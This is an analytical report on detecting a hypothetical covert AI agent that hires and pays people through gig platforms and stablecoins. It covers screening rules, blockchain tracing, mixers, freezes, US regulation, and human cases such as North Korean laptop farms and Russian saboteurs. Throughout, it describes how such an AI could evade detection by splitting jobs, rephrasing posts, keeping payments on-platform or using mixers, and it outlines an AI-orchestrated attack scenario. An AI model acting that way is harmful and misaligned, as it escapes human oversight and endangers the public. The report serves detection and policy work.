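The two researchers separately judged whether each post was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.86 for the first judgment and 0.81 for the second. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

| Class | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Create email and phone accounts, up to 100 workers at $12 to $15 |
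| Identity proxy | 4 | Pose as another software engineer in job interviews, $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Telephone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account, 500 places at $1 |
| One-time passcode requests | 1 | Help with a login code, $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

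Some of the labels that both researchers agreed on are generous. For example, both gave the security-relevant label to an agent's request for someone to bring a cold drink to a man outside a venue in Barcelona. Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, quotes more of the post in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). The agent wrote that "my human David" needed someone to meet him with a Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar found no apparent human review behind the job, but David was presumably expecting the drink.

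The serious examples are not unique to AI agents either. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from long before AI agents could hire anyone, which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk. The $15 account-creation job and the interview job both came through RentAHuman's ordinary website.

### Testing the seven rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven screening rules and applied them to the same 303 posts. The rules looked for:

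- account-creation terms
- shared login details
- contact or payment outside the platform
- requests for login codes
- demands for confidentiality or impersonation
- many places at a low price
- social media following

Together they flagged 52 posts, of which the researchers counted 51 as abuse and one as a false positive. This result would be far better than anything banks achieve if it held elsewhere, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would.

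The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the posts, which they say prevents circularity. This order kept the rules from shaping the original labels, but the researchers had already read every post when they chose the keywords, so a good score on those posts was to be expected. A fair test would use posts they had not seen. The rules also influenced two of the final labels. After the rules flagged two posts that one researcher had considered borderline, the pair discussed them and counted them as abuse. Without that discussion, there might have been three false positives.

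The totals don't match. The six classes add up to 35 posts, and the researchers put two posts in two classes each, so there may be only 33 different ones. Yet they report 51 correct flags. Since every security-relevant post was supposed to receive a class, at least 16 of the 51 are unexplained. Most of the gap could come from the rule about many places at a low price, which alone produced 35 flags. (The text instead credits the rule about outside contact, with 18 flags, as having the broadest reach.)

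If only the 35 classified posts were abusive and the rules caught them all, 17 of the 52 flags were wrong. About 67% of the flags would then be correct instead of 98%, and the rules would have flagged about 6% of the harmless posts instead of 0.4%. A site with 10,000 harmless posts a month would get more than 600 false alarms instead of 40. The reported false positives also exclude obvious test posts and spam, although a moderator would still have to deal with any that the rules flagged.

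Even perfect rules of this kind would detect abusive tasks, not AI payers. If the platform payer asked 600 people, one at a time, to photograph a shopfront for $25 and kept its messages on the site, none of the seven rules would flag it. The researchers point out that a sophisticated poster could rephrase a request or split a large job into smaller ones.

### Unfilled jobs and unpaid work

The study also provides little evidence about payments, because few of the jobs led to one. The 303 posts offered 12,049 places for workers. In one part of the paper, the share of places filled is given as 0.8%, or about 96. In another, 295 of the 303 posts are counted as at least partly filled, which can't be right, because 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 is probably the number of places filled, which would make the share about 2.4%. On either figure, roughly 98% or more of the places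 were empty.

Some people may have worked without being paid. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 posts marked as completed, 35 had no filled places, which the researchers take as a sign that unpaid work was widespread. Posters may also have closed jobs that nobody did, so the figure doesn't show how common unpaid work was.

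Unpaid work is a serious gap in a tripwire based on payments. An AI could have applicants do small tasks during the application stage, leaving no payment to detect. But cheated workers complain, so a covert AI would probably be willing to pay $25 to keep them quiet.

### What workers can notice

Workers notice things that the platform's software can't, such as who else was at the address or what the parcel felt like, but each worker usually sees only one job. Krook imagines an AI agent planning a terrorist attack that hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, and others to rent storage space, find out where a sporting event will be held and buy tickets. Each task is legal and ordinary. English law would treat workers who knew nothing of the plan as "innocent agents", people used by someone else to commit a crime, and would normally hold the planner responsible. But an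 AI can't be prosecuted, so there might be nobody to hold responsible.

Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* points out that one AI could pay for all the pieces of such a plan from a single wallet. This suggests that platforms could screen jobs better by reading all of a payer's orders together. Mehta and Deshkumar's rules judged each post separately. A language model could read the platform payer's 600 descriptions in minutes and might flag that 14 of them concerned the same person's house.

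This would still produce false alarms, because insurers, estate agents and market researchers all buy photographs of buildings. On its front page, RentAHuman suggests sending someone "to inspect a storefront, collect a package, or document an event" (RentAHuman), and an AI doing reconnaissance could order the same tasks.

Workers could still report a payer that behaves strangely, for example by refusing every phone call or giving no sensible reason for a job. They might sometimes hold the best evidence available. Krook suggests that an agent might tell a worker that it had decided to order something other than what its human asked for. Unlike a payment record, such a message would show directly that the AI was acting without permission.

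Platforms mostly teach workers how to avoid being cheated. Upwork tells freelancers to report requests for free work, distrust offers that seem too good to be true, and never accept payment outside the site (Upwork). A worker who followed this advice would have no reason to report an AI that paid promptly through the platform.

Reviewers would also have to pick out reports about AI payers from many others. TransUnion's *Gig Economy Infographic* describes a survey in which nearly half of gig workers reported fraud or abuse, though TransUnion sells identity checks and so has an interest in a high number. Kelly says Upwork reviews every user report, and that most confirm problems its own systems have already caught. A report about a covert AI would be more useful, because those systems would probably have missed it. But a reviewer who checked the client's record would find verified payments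 and good reviews.

The law gives workers mixed incentives. In all five of Krook's scenarios, a worker's criminal liability depends on what they knew, and deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge. Krook expects workers may eventually owe a duty of care to check that an agent isn't giving them unlawful orders. Such a duty would encourage people to ask questions before they accept a job, but it could also discourage them from coming forward after they have done it, especially when the user is anonymous. Krook notes that the workers may then be the only people the police can identify, which would create a strong incentive to hold them responsible.

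### Why a platform might not look

Platforms have commercial reasons to screen for fraud. Stripe's terms make a business responsible for the payments it accepts, even if they turn out to be fraudulent, so a stolen card can cost the platform money. Scams also drive away workers. These incentives apply even where no law requires screening, and they explain why Upwork employs hundreds of trust and safety staff.

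The same incentives give a platform little reason to look for an AI that pays honestly. The platform payer, spending $15,000 a month, would be an excellent customer. Investigating it would take staff time, might offend a legitimate business and wouldn't save the platform any money on disputes. Sites that advertise to AI agents have even less reason to treat automated hiring as suspicious. Stripe is in a similar position because it sells tools that let agents pay.

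Platforms have a strong reason to refuse clearly dangerous jobs, since the publicity from helping an AI organise an attack could ruin them. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bans tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others, and the company can suspend accounts that request them. Such rules let a platform act once it understands what a job is for, but they don't require it to find out who or what ordered the job.

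Legal reform might not do much to change this. Krook considers holding users, developers, workers and the AI itself responsible, but doesn't propose a new duty for the hiring platform. That seems a significant omission, since the platform is the only party likely to have every job description and the payer's account in one place. Help Net Security asked RentAHuman about Krook's paper and had received no reply when it published its article.

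Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that platforms limit how fast each agent or API key can post jobs, and require a person to approve jobs above a certain risk, based on price, category and number of workers. They also want the site to show workers whether each job came through the website, the API or MCP. RentAHuman could do this easily, because the poster's ID already contained the information. An approval step would be more useful against covert AI payers, but only if the platform checked that the approver was a real person with authority over the agent.

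## Cryptocurrency, stablecoins and mixers

The stablecoin payer sends $100 a month to each of 2,000 people from self-hosted wallets and avoids banks, gig platforms and payment processors. But anybody can read the record of every payment without a court order.

### What the ledger shows and hides

A blockchain is a list of transactions. Many computers hold copies and add new entries under common rules, which makes old entries very hard to alter. For each stablecoin transfer, the blockchain records the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. An address is a string of characters derived from a secret key, and whoever holds the key can spend the money held at that address. People can create as many addresses as they like without giving a name.

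The ledger doesn't show who holds the key, why they paid, or whether the payer is a person or a program. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) quotes a joke that "on the blockchain, no one knows you're a refrigerator".

An investigator can use the ledger to look up every payment an address has made or received, and then do the same for the addresses on the other side of those payments. A bank sees only the payments that pass through its own accounts, but it knows its customer's name, which the ledger doesn't record. Some cryptocurrencies, such as Zcash, can conceal both addresses and amounts, but the two largest dollar stablecoins, USDC and Tether's USDT, normally leave them visible.

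### How investigators trace money

Tracing usually starts with grouping addresses that probably have the same owner. A Bitcoin payment can combine money from several addresses, and spending from each one requires its key, so investigators assume that one owner holds all the keys. This assumption is wrong when several people build a joint payment.

Jonas Nick tested this assumption in his 2015 ETH Zurich thesis, *Data-Driven De-Anonymization in Bitcoin*. A flaw in some wallet software leaked which addresses belonged together, which gave Nick approximate ground truth for 37,585 wallets. On average, the simple grouping rule found about 69% of a wallet's addresses.

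Most stablecoins move on other ledgers, such as Ethereum and Tron, where a payment normally comes from a single address, so the rule can't link that address to others. Friedhelm Victor looked for substitutes in *Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum* (2020). The best one relied on exchanges, which typically give each customer their own deposit address and later move the money into a main wallet. If two addresses send money to the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer. Using this and two other clues, Victor grouped 17.9% of active addresses. Victor had no confirmed record of who owned the addresses, so the figure doesn't measure how many were grouped correctly.

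Investigators then follow the money forwards or backwards from a known address. This is easy until the money reaches an exchange. An exchange pools its customers' funds, so only its private records, and not the ledger, link a customer's deposits to their withdrawals.

Names have to come from outside the ledger, but a few can be enough to label many addresses. For *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and noted the addresses involved. By grouping addresses, they extended those labels to more than 1.8 million of them. An early version of their grouping rules wrongly merged a major exchange and the drug market Silk Road into one giant cluster, so they had to make the rules stricter.

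The addresses they labelled belonged to services, not individual customers. To name a customer, the police normally ask the exchange who owns a deposit address. None of these studies measured how often the whole process identifies the right person, so the 69% and 17.9% are success rates for one step.

### Running the stablecoin payer through the ledger

If the stablecoin payer sends all its wages from one address, a diagram of the payments would show that address linked to 2,000 others. Anyone searching for large groups of equal payments could find these payments.

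The star pattern doesn't identify anyone, however, and plenty of innocent activity has the same shape. Crypto projects often give tokens to thousands of wallets at once, in promotions called airdrops. An airdrop usually happens once and often involves the project's own new token, so an analyst might rule it out after a second month of payments. But 2,000 people receiving $100 in stablecoins every month could also be a payroll, an aid programme or a company rewarding customers for referrals.

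An analyst could next look at where the payer gets the $200,000 it needs each month. If it withdraws the tokens from an exchange, that exchange has a KYC file, and the payer needed a willing person or a false identity to open the account, as it would at a bank. If customers pay it in stablecoins for online work, there may be no such file. If it stole the tokens, tracing firms may already have labelled them, and exchanges might refuse them when the workers try to sell.

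The ledger is much more useful once somebody suspects one of the payments. If a worker shows the police a $100 transfer for a strange errand, an investigator can list the other 1,999 recipients within minutes. To get the same list for the company payer, the investigator would need help from its bank or payroll firm. Investigators could also easily connect reports from different exchanges, because the reports could all include the same sending address.

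If all the payments come from one address, a single report could expose the whole payroll, provided that whoever reads it looks up the address. This makes exposure more likely than in the earlier calculation, where investigators might have needed two reports to see a connection.

The investigator would still have only a list of addresses, not names. If, for illustration, half the workers had sold their tokens at exchanges that checked their identity, the police could obtain about 1,000 names, though the payer might still be known only by its address. They could then ask those workers what they had done and who had hired them. The workers might also have kept the messages, which would reveal far more about the payer than any transfer.

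Wages sent from many addresses would not form a single star, with one payer at the center. But those addresses would need funding too, and tracing it might lead back to a common source. Investigators could also link the payments by their monthly timing.

### Mixers and anonymity sets

A mixer is meant to stop investigators from following money through the ledger. Many users deposit money into a common pool and later withdraw the same value to different addresses. In older mixers, an operator runs the pool, knows who is owed what and could keep records or steal the money. Newer ones, such as Tornado Cash, instead use a smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain and can hold and send money. Each user deposits a standard amount and later withdraws it by giving the program a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one.

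The anonymity set is the group of deposits that could have funded a given withdrawal. If it contains 100 equally likely deposits, an investigator who guesses has a 1% chance of being right. Ordinary clues can make the set smaller:

- **Amounts.** If one person makes 37 standard deposits and 37 standard withdrawals soon reach a single address, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.
- **Timing.** A withdrawal can't come from a later deposit, and people who are in a hurry tend to withdraw soon after they deposit.
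- **Thin use.** A pool that only three people have used offers an anonymity set of three at most.

Users also make mistakes, such as withdrawing to an address that has already dealt with the depositing one.

Researchers have measured how much these clues help. Malte Möser, Rainer Böhme and Dominic Breuker sent their own bitcoins through three early mixers for *An Inquiry into Money Laundering Tools in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2013) and could link their withdrawals to their deposits at only one. Zhipeng Wang and colleagues studied newer mixers in *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2023). They shrank the anonymity set by an average of 27% for the most popular mixer on Ethereum and 46% for the most popular one on Binance's blockchain. At those rates, a set of 100 deposits would still contain 73 on Ethereum or 54 on Binance's blockchain, far too many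 to identify the depositor.

Raffaele Cristodaro, Benjamin Kraner and Claudio Tessone examined the mixer Tornado Cash on three blockchains in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025). They linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals to a deposit because users had carelessly reused addresses or moved money directly between them. Matching deposits and withdrawals by their order in time added 15 to 22 percentage points. There were too many timing matches to be chance, but individual matches could still be wrong. Even if all were right, about two-thirds or more of the withdrawals would remain unlinked.

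So a mixer can defeat tracing for a user who avoids obvious mistakes, and a capable AI may well avoid them. But mixing would hide only where the stablecoin payer's money came from. The 2,000 wage payments would still be on the ledger, and workers could still report them. Mixing could also draw attention to the payer, since exchanges often treat money from a mixer as suspicious.

### Does crypto free an AI from the banks?

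Marino and Juels think it largely could. Ordinary money has to pass through institutions that governments can order to monitor, block or freeze payments, but cryptocurrency was designed to work without them. An AI agent with its own keys can send money that nobody can stop or reverse, which they call *autonomy*. Its payments also can't easily be linked to it, which they call *anonymity*. A rogue AI that traded routinely to build up funds might look like any other trader until it was too late.

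Marino and Juels identify a third danger, *automaticity*, that affects hiring. People hesitate to work for an anonymous stranger who might not pay. A smart contract can hold the fee and release it automatically when agreed evidence arrives, so the worker doesn't have to trust the payer. The paper's examples include a contract that offers a bounty for an assassination. The escrow on a site like RentAHuman already solves the same problem for a $25 photograph, so smart contracts would be most useful for jobs that no platform would allow.

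Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, is more hopeful. Denton works on payment operations at the Bank but was writing in a personal capacity. The post accepts that agents could hold crypto wallets and pay under pseudonyms. But it argues that most meaningful economic activity, including labour markets, is still tied to the regulated financial system, and that people using crypto still need places to exchange it for ordinary money. Even decentralised networks tend to develop a few important hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers, that governments could monitor. (Denton also proposes special controls on wallets that agents operate.)

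The two sides agree more than they seem to. Marino and Juels accept that governments can exert control where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money, but they expect a capable agent to avoid that control by using exchanges with weak checks, using mixers or spending stablecoins directly. Denton thinks imperfect enforcement can work if it causes enough friction.

Both discuss an agent that has to get through the off-ramp itself. An AI that earns stablecoins and pays wages in them may never need to. Its workers will need to cash out to pay rent and other bills, but most of them have no reason to hide, so they would open exchange accounts in their own names and pass every check. Denton is probably right that a regulated firm will see much of the money, but the firm will see only an identified person selling $100 of tokens. It can't block the AI's wages at the off-ramp unless someone has told it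 which address to look for.

### How workers cash out

There is no good survey of how gig workers convert stablecoins into ordinary money. The available figures suggest that most workers prefer to be paid in ordinary money when they can choose. Deel, a payroll company that lets contractors decide how to withdraw their earnings, reported that about 5% of withdrawals were in crypto in the first half of 2022, most of them in Latin America. This figure is old and comes from one company, but it is consistent with RentAHuman, where Stripe payouts are the main documented route and the crypto option is hard to confirm.

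Direct spending is also small by world standards. The consultancy McKinsey and the data firm Artemis estimated that people and businesses made about $390 billion of genuine stablecoin payments in 2025, roughly 0.02% of all payments. Much of that was between businesses. Cards linked to stablecoins let people spend them in ordinary shops, but the card issuer normally checks the user's identity.

Stablecoins are more widely used in some countries. Marino and Juels cite an estimate that people in Turkey transact more than 4% of the country's annual GDP in stablecoins. That figure may include savings and trading, so it doesn't measure how much people spend on everyday purchases. But where many people want digital dollars, a worker can sell tokens to a neighbour or pay a supplier with them without involving a regulated firm. An AI that only needed errands done in such a place could hire people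 who already used stablecoins. Some people are also willing to take crypto from strangers for much worse work, including sabotage.

Foreign off-ramps vary a lot too. The United States can cut a foreign firm off from its banks, as it did with Huione Group, a Cambodian financial group that it considers a money laundering concern. In June 2026 the Treasury proposed extending that measure to H-Pay Service and any "successor entity", according to FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026). The second term suggests that a business can move to a new name faster than regulators can write rules. In November FinCEN also cut off the crypto exchange MEXC, according to 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026).

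Denton's reply therefore holds for most workers today, though less so where people already use stablecoins as everyday money. The post qualifies the claim with "at least at present".

### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer can freeze funds by adding an address to a blacklist in the token's smart contract, which stops the tokens there from moving. Marino and Juels write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen, but later note that the issuers of USDC and Tether can freeze funds. Their first statement is true of Bitcoin, which has no issuer.

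Issuers use this power regularly. According to AMLBot, a company that sells crypto compliance tools, Tether froze about $3.3 billion at more than 7,000 addresses between 2023 and 2025, while Circle, which issues USDC, froze about $109 million at about 370 addresses. Tether's token is larger and more popular with criminals, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the companies' policies also differ. An AI payer's risk of having its funds frozen would depend partly on which token it used.

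An issuer can freeze funds quickly once it has decided to act. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle froze more than $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses almost immediately. Tether's process has taken longer, because several people have to approve a freeze, and their first step appears on the ledger before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot found that in one case 44 minutes passed between the two. In 2025 it estimated that users had moved more than $78 million out of addresses during such gaps since 2017. Software that watched the ledger could react to the first step within seconds.

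The decision to freeze takes longer, and nobody publishes how long it usually takes after the first suspicion. An issuer generally wants a police request, a court order or clear evidence of theft. It might have none of these if the stablecoin payer earned its money and paid for lawful errands.

A freeze could also come too late to catch much money. If the payer collects money during the month and pays everyone on the last day, its address might hold nearly $200,000 the day before payday and almost nothing the day after. The issuer could freeze the workers' tokens as well, but that would take wages from up to 2,000 people who may have done nothing wrong, and the work would already be finished.

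A freeze just before payday could be very effective, though. The payer would lose a month's budget, and 2,000 unpaid workers would complain, some of them to the police. The freeze would also alert the payer that somebody suspected it, as closing a bank account would.

### The law on mixers and wallets

The Treasury's sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash. Blockworks notes that US authorities had linked it and another mixer, Blender.io, to North Korean money laundering. According to Wang and colleagues, the sanctions reduced Tornado Cash's daily deposits by more than 80%, which left remaining users with fewer deposits to hide theirs among.

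In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the unchangeable code that runs the mixer Tornado Cash. The court held that the code was not property the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and using Tornado Cash is no longer a sanctions offence in itself, though laundering stolen money through it is still a crime. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of its developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The appeals ruling was about code that nobody controls, so it would not stop a court from ordering the seizure of tokens in a covert AI's wallet.

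Two US rules from 1995 cover transfers of $3,000 or more. The Recordkeeping Rule requires financial firms to keep information about the sender and recipient, and the Travel Rule requires them to pass some of it to the next firm that handles the transfer (PublicNow, 2024). FinCEN has long held that both rules apply to cryptocurrency. FinCEN's *Threshold for the Requirement To Collect, Retain, and Transmit Information* (2020) proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad and explicitly including cryptocurrency in the rules. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew the proposal in November 2026, citing the time that had passed and changes in crypto markets and the law, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

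The stablecoin payer's $100 wages would have been below even the lower threshold. When a payment comes from a self-hosted wallet, there is no sending firm to pass on any details. The European Union partly closed this gap at the end of 2024, when it began requiring its crypto firms to collect sender details for transfers of any size. If the money comes from a self-hosted wallet, the firm has to get those details from its own customer. A worker in Lisbon might have to tell an exchange who sent the $100, but could unknowingly name a company that doesn't exist.

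A month before the Travel Rule decision, on October 5, 2026, FinCEN (2026) announced that it was withdrawing two other crypto proposals as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. The Federal Register gives their titles:

- *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets*, which dates from December 2020 and dealt with self-hosted wallets, called "unhosted" in the text.
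- *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing*, which dates from October 2023.

The wallet proposal would have required banks and money services businesses to keep records and verify their customers for certain transactions above $3,000 with self-hosted wallets, and to report those above $10,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The proposal had been dormant for some time. Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* reported its withdrawal in August 2024, so the October notice was partly a formality.

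The mixing proposal would have required financial firms to record and report transactions linked to another country if they suspected a mixer was involved. Pape (2026), in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, described ransomware as the proposal's original target.

Neither proposal took effect, so withdrawing them removed no existing protection. The table shows how each measure would affect the stablecoin payer, assuming that each month it buys its $200,000 of tokens from a US exchange and withdraws them in one transfer.

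| Measure | Status | $100 wage | $200,000 withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordkeeping and Travel Rules | In force from $3,000 | Not covered | The exchange keeps a record but has no other firm to pass it to |
| $250 cross-border threshold | Withdrawn November 2026 | Not covered | No change, since it is already above $3,000 |
| Wallet proposal | Withdrawn October 2026 | Not covered | The exchange would have reported it |
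| Mixing proposal | Withdrawn October 2026 | Covered only if the worker's exchange suspected mixing | Covered only if the exchange suspected mixing |

The wallet proposal is therefore the biggest loss for detecting this payer, because it would have produced a monthly report naming a customer. But that report would have been one of a great many, and many honest traders move $200,000 to their own wallets. The exchange can still file a suspicious activity report if it finds the withdrawals odd.

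### New duties for stablecoin issuers

The United States is tightening its rules for stablecoin issuers while dropping rules for wallets and mixers. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, created a federal licensing system for stablecoin issuers and takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Many issuers already had anti-money-laundering duties as money transmitters, according to Sidley, but the Act makes those duties explicit.

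In April 2026, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2026), proposed the detailed requirements. Issuers would have to run anti-money-laundering and sanctions programmes, follow the Travel Rule, and have the technical ability to block, freeze and reject transactions. These rules would take effect 12 months after the final version is issued, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. In June, FinCEN, OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and NCUA (2026) also proposed requiring issuers to verify their customers' identities, with comments due by August 21.

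Whether an issuer must report the stablecoin payer may depend on whether the payments happen in the primary or the secondary market. In the primary market, customers, mostly exchanges and trading firms, buy tokens from the issuer or redeem them. Everyone else trades and pays in the secondary market, which is where the payer and its 2,000 workers would be. Most illicit stablecoin activity also happens there, according to the April proposal as described by Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Yet Greenberg Traurig describes the duty to file suspicious activity reports as covering primary-market transactions, so an issuer could see one address pay 2,000 people every month without having to report it.

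The power to freeze would extend further. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that issuers' obligations would reach secondary-market activity, and that the proposal treats a seizure warrant as the typical order issuers would have to obey. Investigators would still have to find the payer's address and convince a judge that it was connected with a crime, but the issuer would then have to freeze the tokens there, even if the payer had never been its customer. That would make freezes more dependable.

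## How covert human paymasters were found out

No public case exists of a covert AI payer being caught, so the nearest evidence comes from people who secretly paid strangers from a distance. North Korean IT workers have paid Americans to host their laptops, Russian handlers have hired saboteurs over Telegram, and fraudsters recruit thousands of money mules. Banks often find the mules, but in the other two kinds of scheme, payment records mostly became useful after something else had exposed it.

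### Paying Americans to host laptops

In May 2022 the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned companies that North Korea had sent thousands of IT workers around the world. The US Department of Justice (2025) summarises the warning in an indictment and describes how the workers use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs. Most of the money goes to the North Korean state as wages, whereas an AI payer would be sending money out. But the workers also pay people in the United States to accept the laptops that employers send and keep them online, so that a new employee seems to be connecting from Arizona rather than China.

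Christina Chapman, one of these helpers, got a LinkedIn message asking her to "be the U.S. face" of a company that found jobs for overseas IT workers, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. She did the work for about three years. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that she charged the workers $176,850, about 1% of what they earned from 309 US companies, and became so busy that she hired two assistants. She told the FBI she did not know North Korea was involved.

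Employers paid some of the wages by cheque or direct deposit into Chapman's own accounts, and she sent the money abroad, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The FBI searched her home in October 2023 and found more than 90 laptops. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a broader service. According to FBI agent Booth's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*, he rented out accounts on freelance sites and with online money transmitters, and found people to host laptops. Didenko managed as many as 871 identities and had about 79 computers in at least three US homes. His own accounts with money transmitters received about $920,000 from July 2018.

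The people hosting the computers got very little of this. Between February and December 2023, Didenko sent one host in Virginia 16 payments totalling $2,030.53, 13 of them for $100. A host in Tennessee received $130, and another woman there received $8 and then $50. These payments would have looked to the money transmitter like small transfers between friends. The scheme's financial records go back to January 2018, and prosecutors unsealed the case in May 2024, so it ran for about six years.

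### What exposed the laptop farms

The IRS's account doesn't explain what first led investigators to Chapman. According to a Fox News column, investigators noticed that dozens of remote hires listed the same Arizona address. This is plausible, but the column is weak evidence because it also puts her fees at $800,000 or more, over four times the court's figure.

The evidence about how employers caught individual workers is better. Heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* reports that Amazon's security software raised an alarm because one worker's keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach the company's servers, when a few dozen would have been normal. Amazon watched the worker for a few days, obtained their job application and then fired them. Heise places the worker's laptop in the home of a woman who appears to be Chapman, which can be right only if the alarm came before the FBI's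 search in October 2023.

eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* reports that Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said the company found the worker only because it was looking for North Koreans. Government warnings presumably gave companies a reason to look. The United States issued advisories in 2022, in October 2023 (with South Korea), in May 2024 about Americans who host laptops, and in January 2025 about data theft and extortion. Amazon's case gives some support for issuing an advisory about AI payers, although Chapman carried on for 17 months after the first warning.

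People whose identities the workers had stolen sometimes noticed too. In the Didenko case, one man received a laptop from a company he had never worked for. He also told another company that an impostor had got a job there in his name, and it dismissed the impostor. Three video interviews and a background check had not exposed the impostor. In the Chapman case, the state refused one victim unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number.

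Other employers never noticed, including the founder of a Californian cryptocurrency start-up, who learned from the FBI that he had paid a North Korean engineer tens of thousands of dollars (CNN, 2024). The State Department also pays for tips, and CNN reports that it gave two people $5 million each for information that helped disrupt a financial scheme benefiting North Korea.

Payment firms' checks made Didenko's business less convenient, but he and his customers learned to work around them. When a customer's $2,000 transfer took two days to go through in September 2022, Didenko advised him to break up large amounts. When another customer expected about $12,000 from two employers on the same payday, Didenko suggested using a second account. His records on Trello, a project-planning tool, included screenshots of conversations about account suspensions.

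Identity checks were even less of an obstacle. Between June and October 2023, Didenko set up three accounts with one money transmitter at a single customer's request, all in the same Texan's name and each using a Ukrainian passport. Two of the passports had different photographs but identical signatures.

A bank's report may still have started one of these investigations. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, so prosecutors normally leave them out of court papers, and Booth notes that his affidavit doesn't contain everything he knows. The public record therefore probably undercounts financial alerts, though nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

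### Saboteurs hired over Telegram

Russian sabotage in Europe is a closer parallel to covert hiring by an AI. A remote handler finds strangers online, gives each a small part of the work and hides who is paying. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the think tank GLOBSEC and ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, involving 172 known perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and nearly all were motivated by money.

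The pay is modest. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from a British defence think tank, describes recruiters offering a few dollars to spray graffiti, $400 to put up a camera and up to $10,000 to kill someone. Lrytas' *Perspėja* reported in July 2026 that journalists at the Polish outlet Vot Tak had found a Telegram network offering $1,500 to $3,000 for arson attacks in the European Union. According to ICCT, handlers often start people on simple tasks for very small sums, then raise the pay and the danger. Some handlers don't pay what they promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius got a used car instead of €10,000.

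Cryptocurrency is the most common way to pay, but handlers also use cash and ordinary bank accounts. RUSI gives two examples in which analysts followed the money:

- Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, received about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland. The coins came from a mining pool, which combines the earnings of thousands of people, so analysts could not tell who had supplied them. Pavan travelled from Denmark to Poland to exchange them for cash.
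- Three saboteurs each received about $1,000 in the stablecoin USDT from a single broker's wallet. Analysts traced all three payments to the same source, probably a broker in Ukraine who exchanged cash for cryptocurrency.

Nobody used a mixer in either case. The handlers made little effort to hide the transfers and usually didn't need to, because authorities typically identify the wallets and payment channels only after they have arrested someone. RUSI suggests that police could spot new saboteurs in real time if they knew which broker wallets to watch. As with the invented stablecoin payer, once someone has identified one payment, it could expose the others.

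The first signal is usually the crime itself. On the night of March 20, 2024, three men in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. They filmed the fire, and the video reached Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old who had arranged the attack for the Russian paramilitary group Wagner. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that the three did not know they were working for Russia. The police knew about the crime because of the fire, but they still had to find Earl and establish who he was working for. Judges sentenced five men in October 2025, 19 months after the fire.

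According to one summary of the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report, *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, authorities foiled 21 of the 110 attacks then known. In October 2025, Romanian and Polish authorities stopped a plan to post incendiary parcels to a courier company's building in Bucharest. ICCT describes a joint operation but doesn't say that payments led the authorities to the plan.

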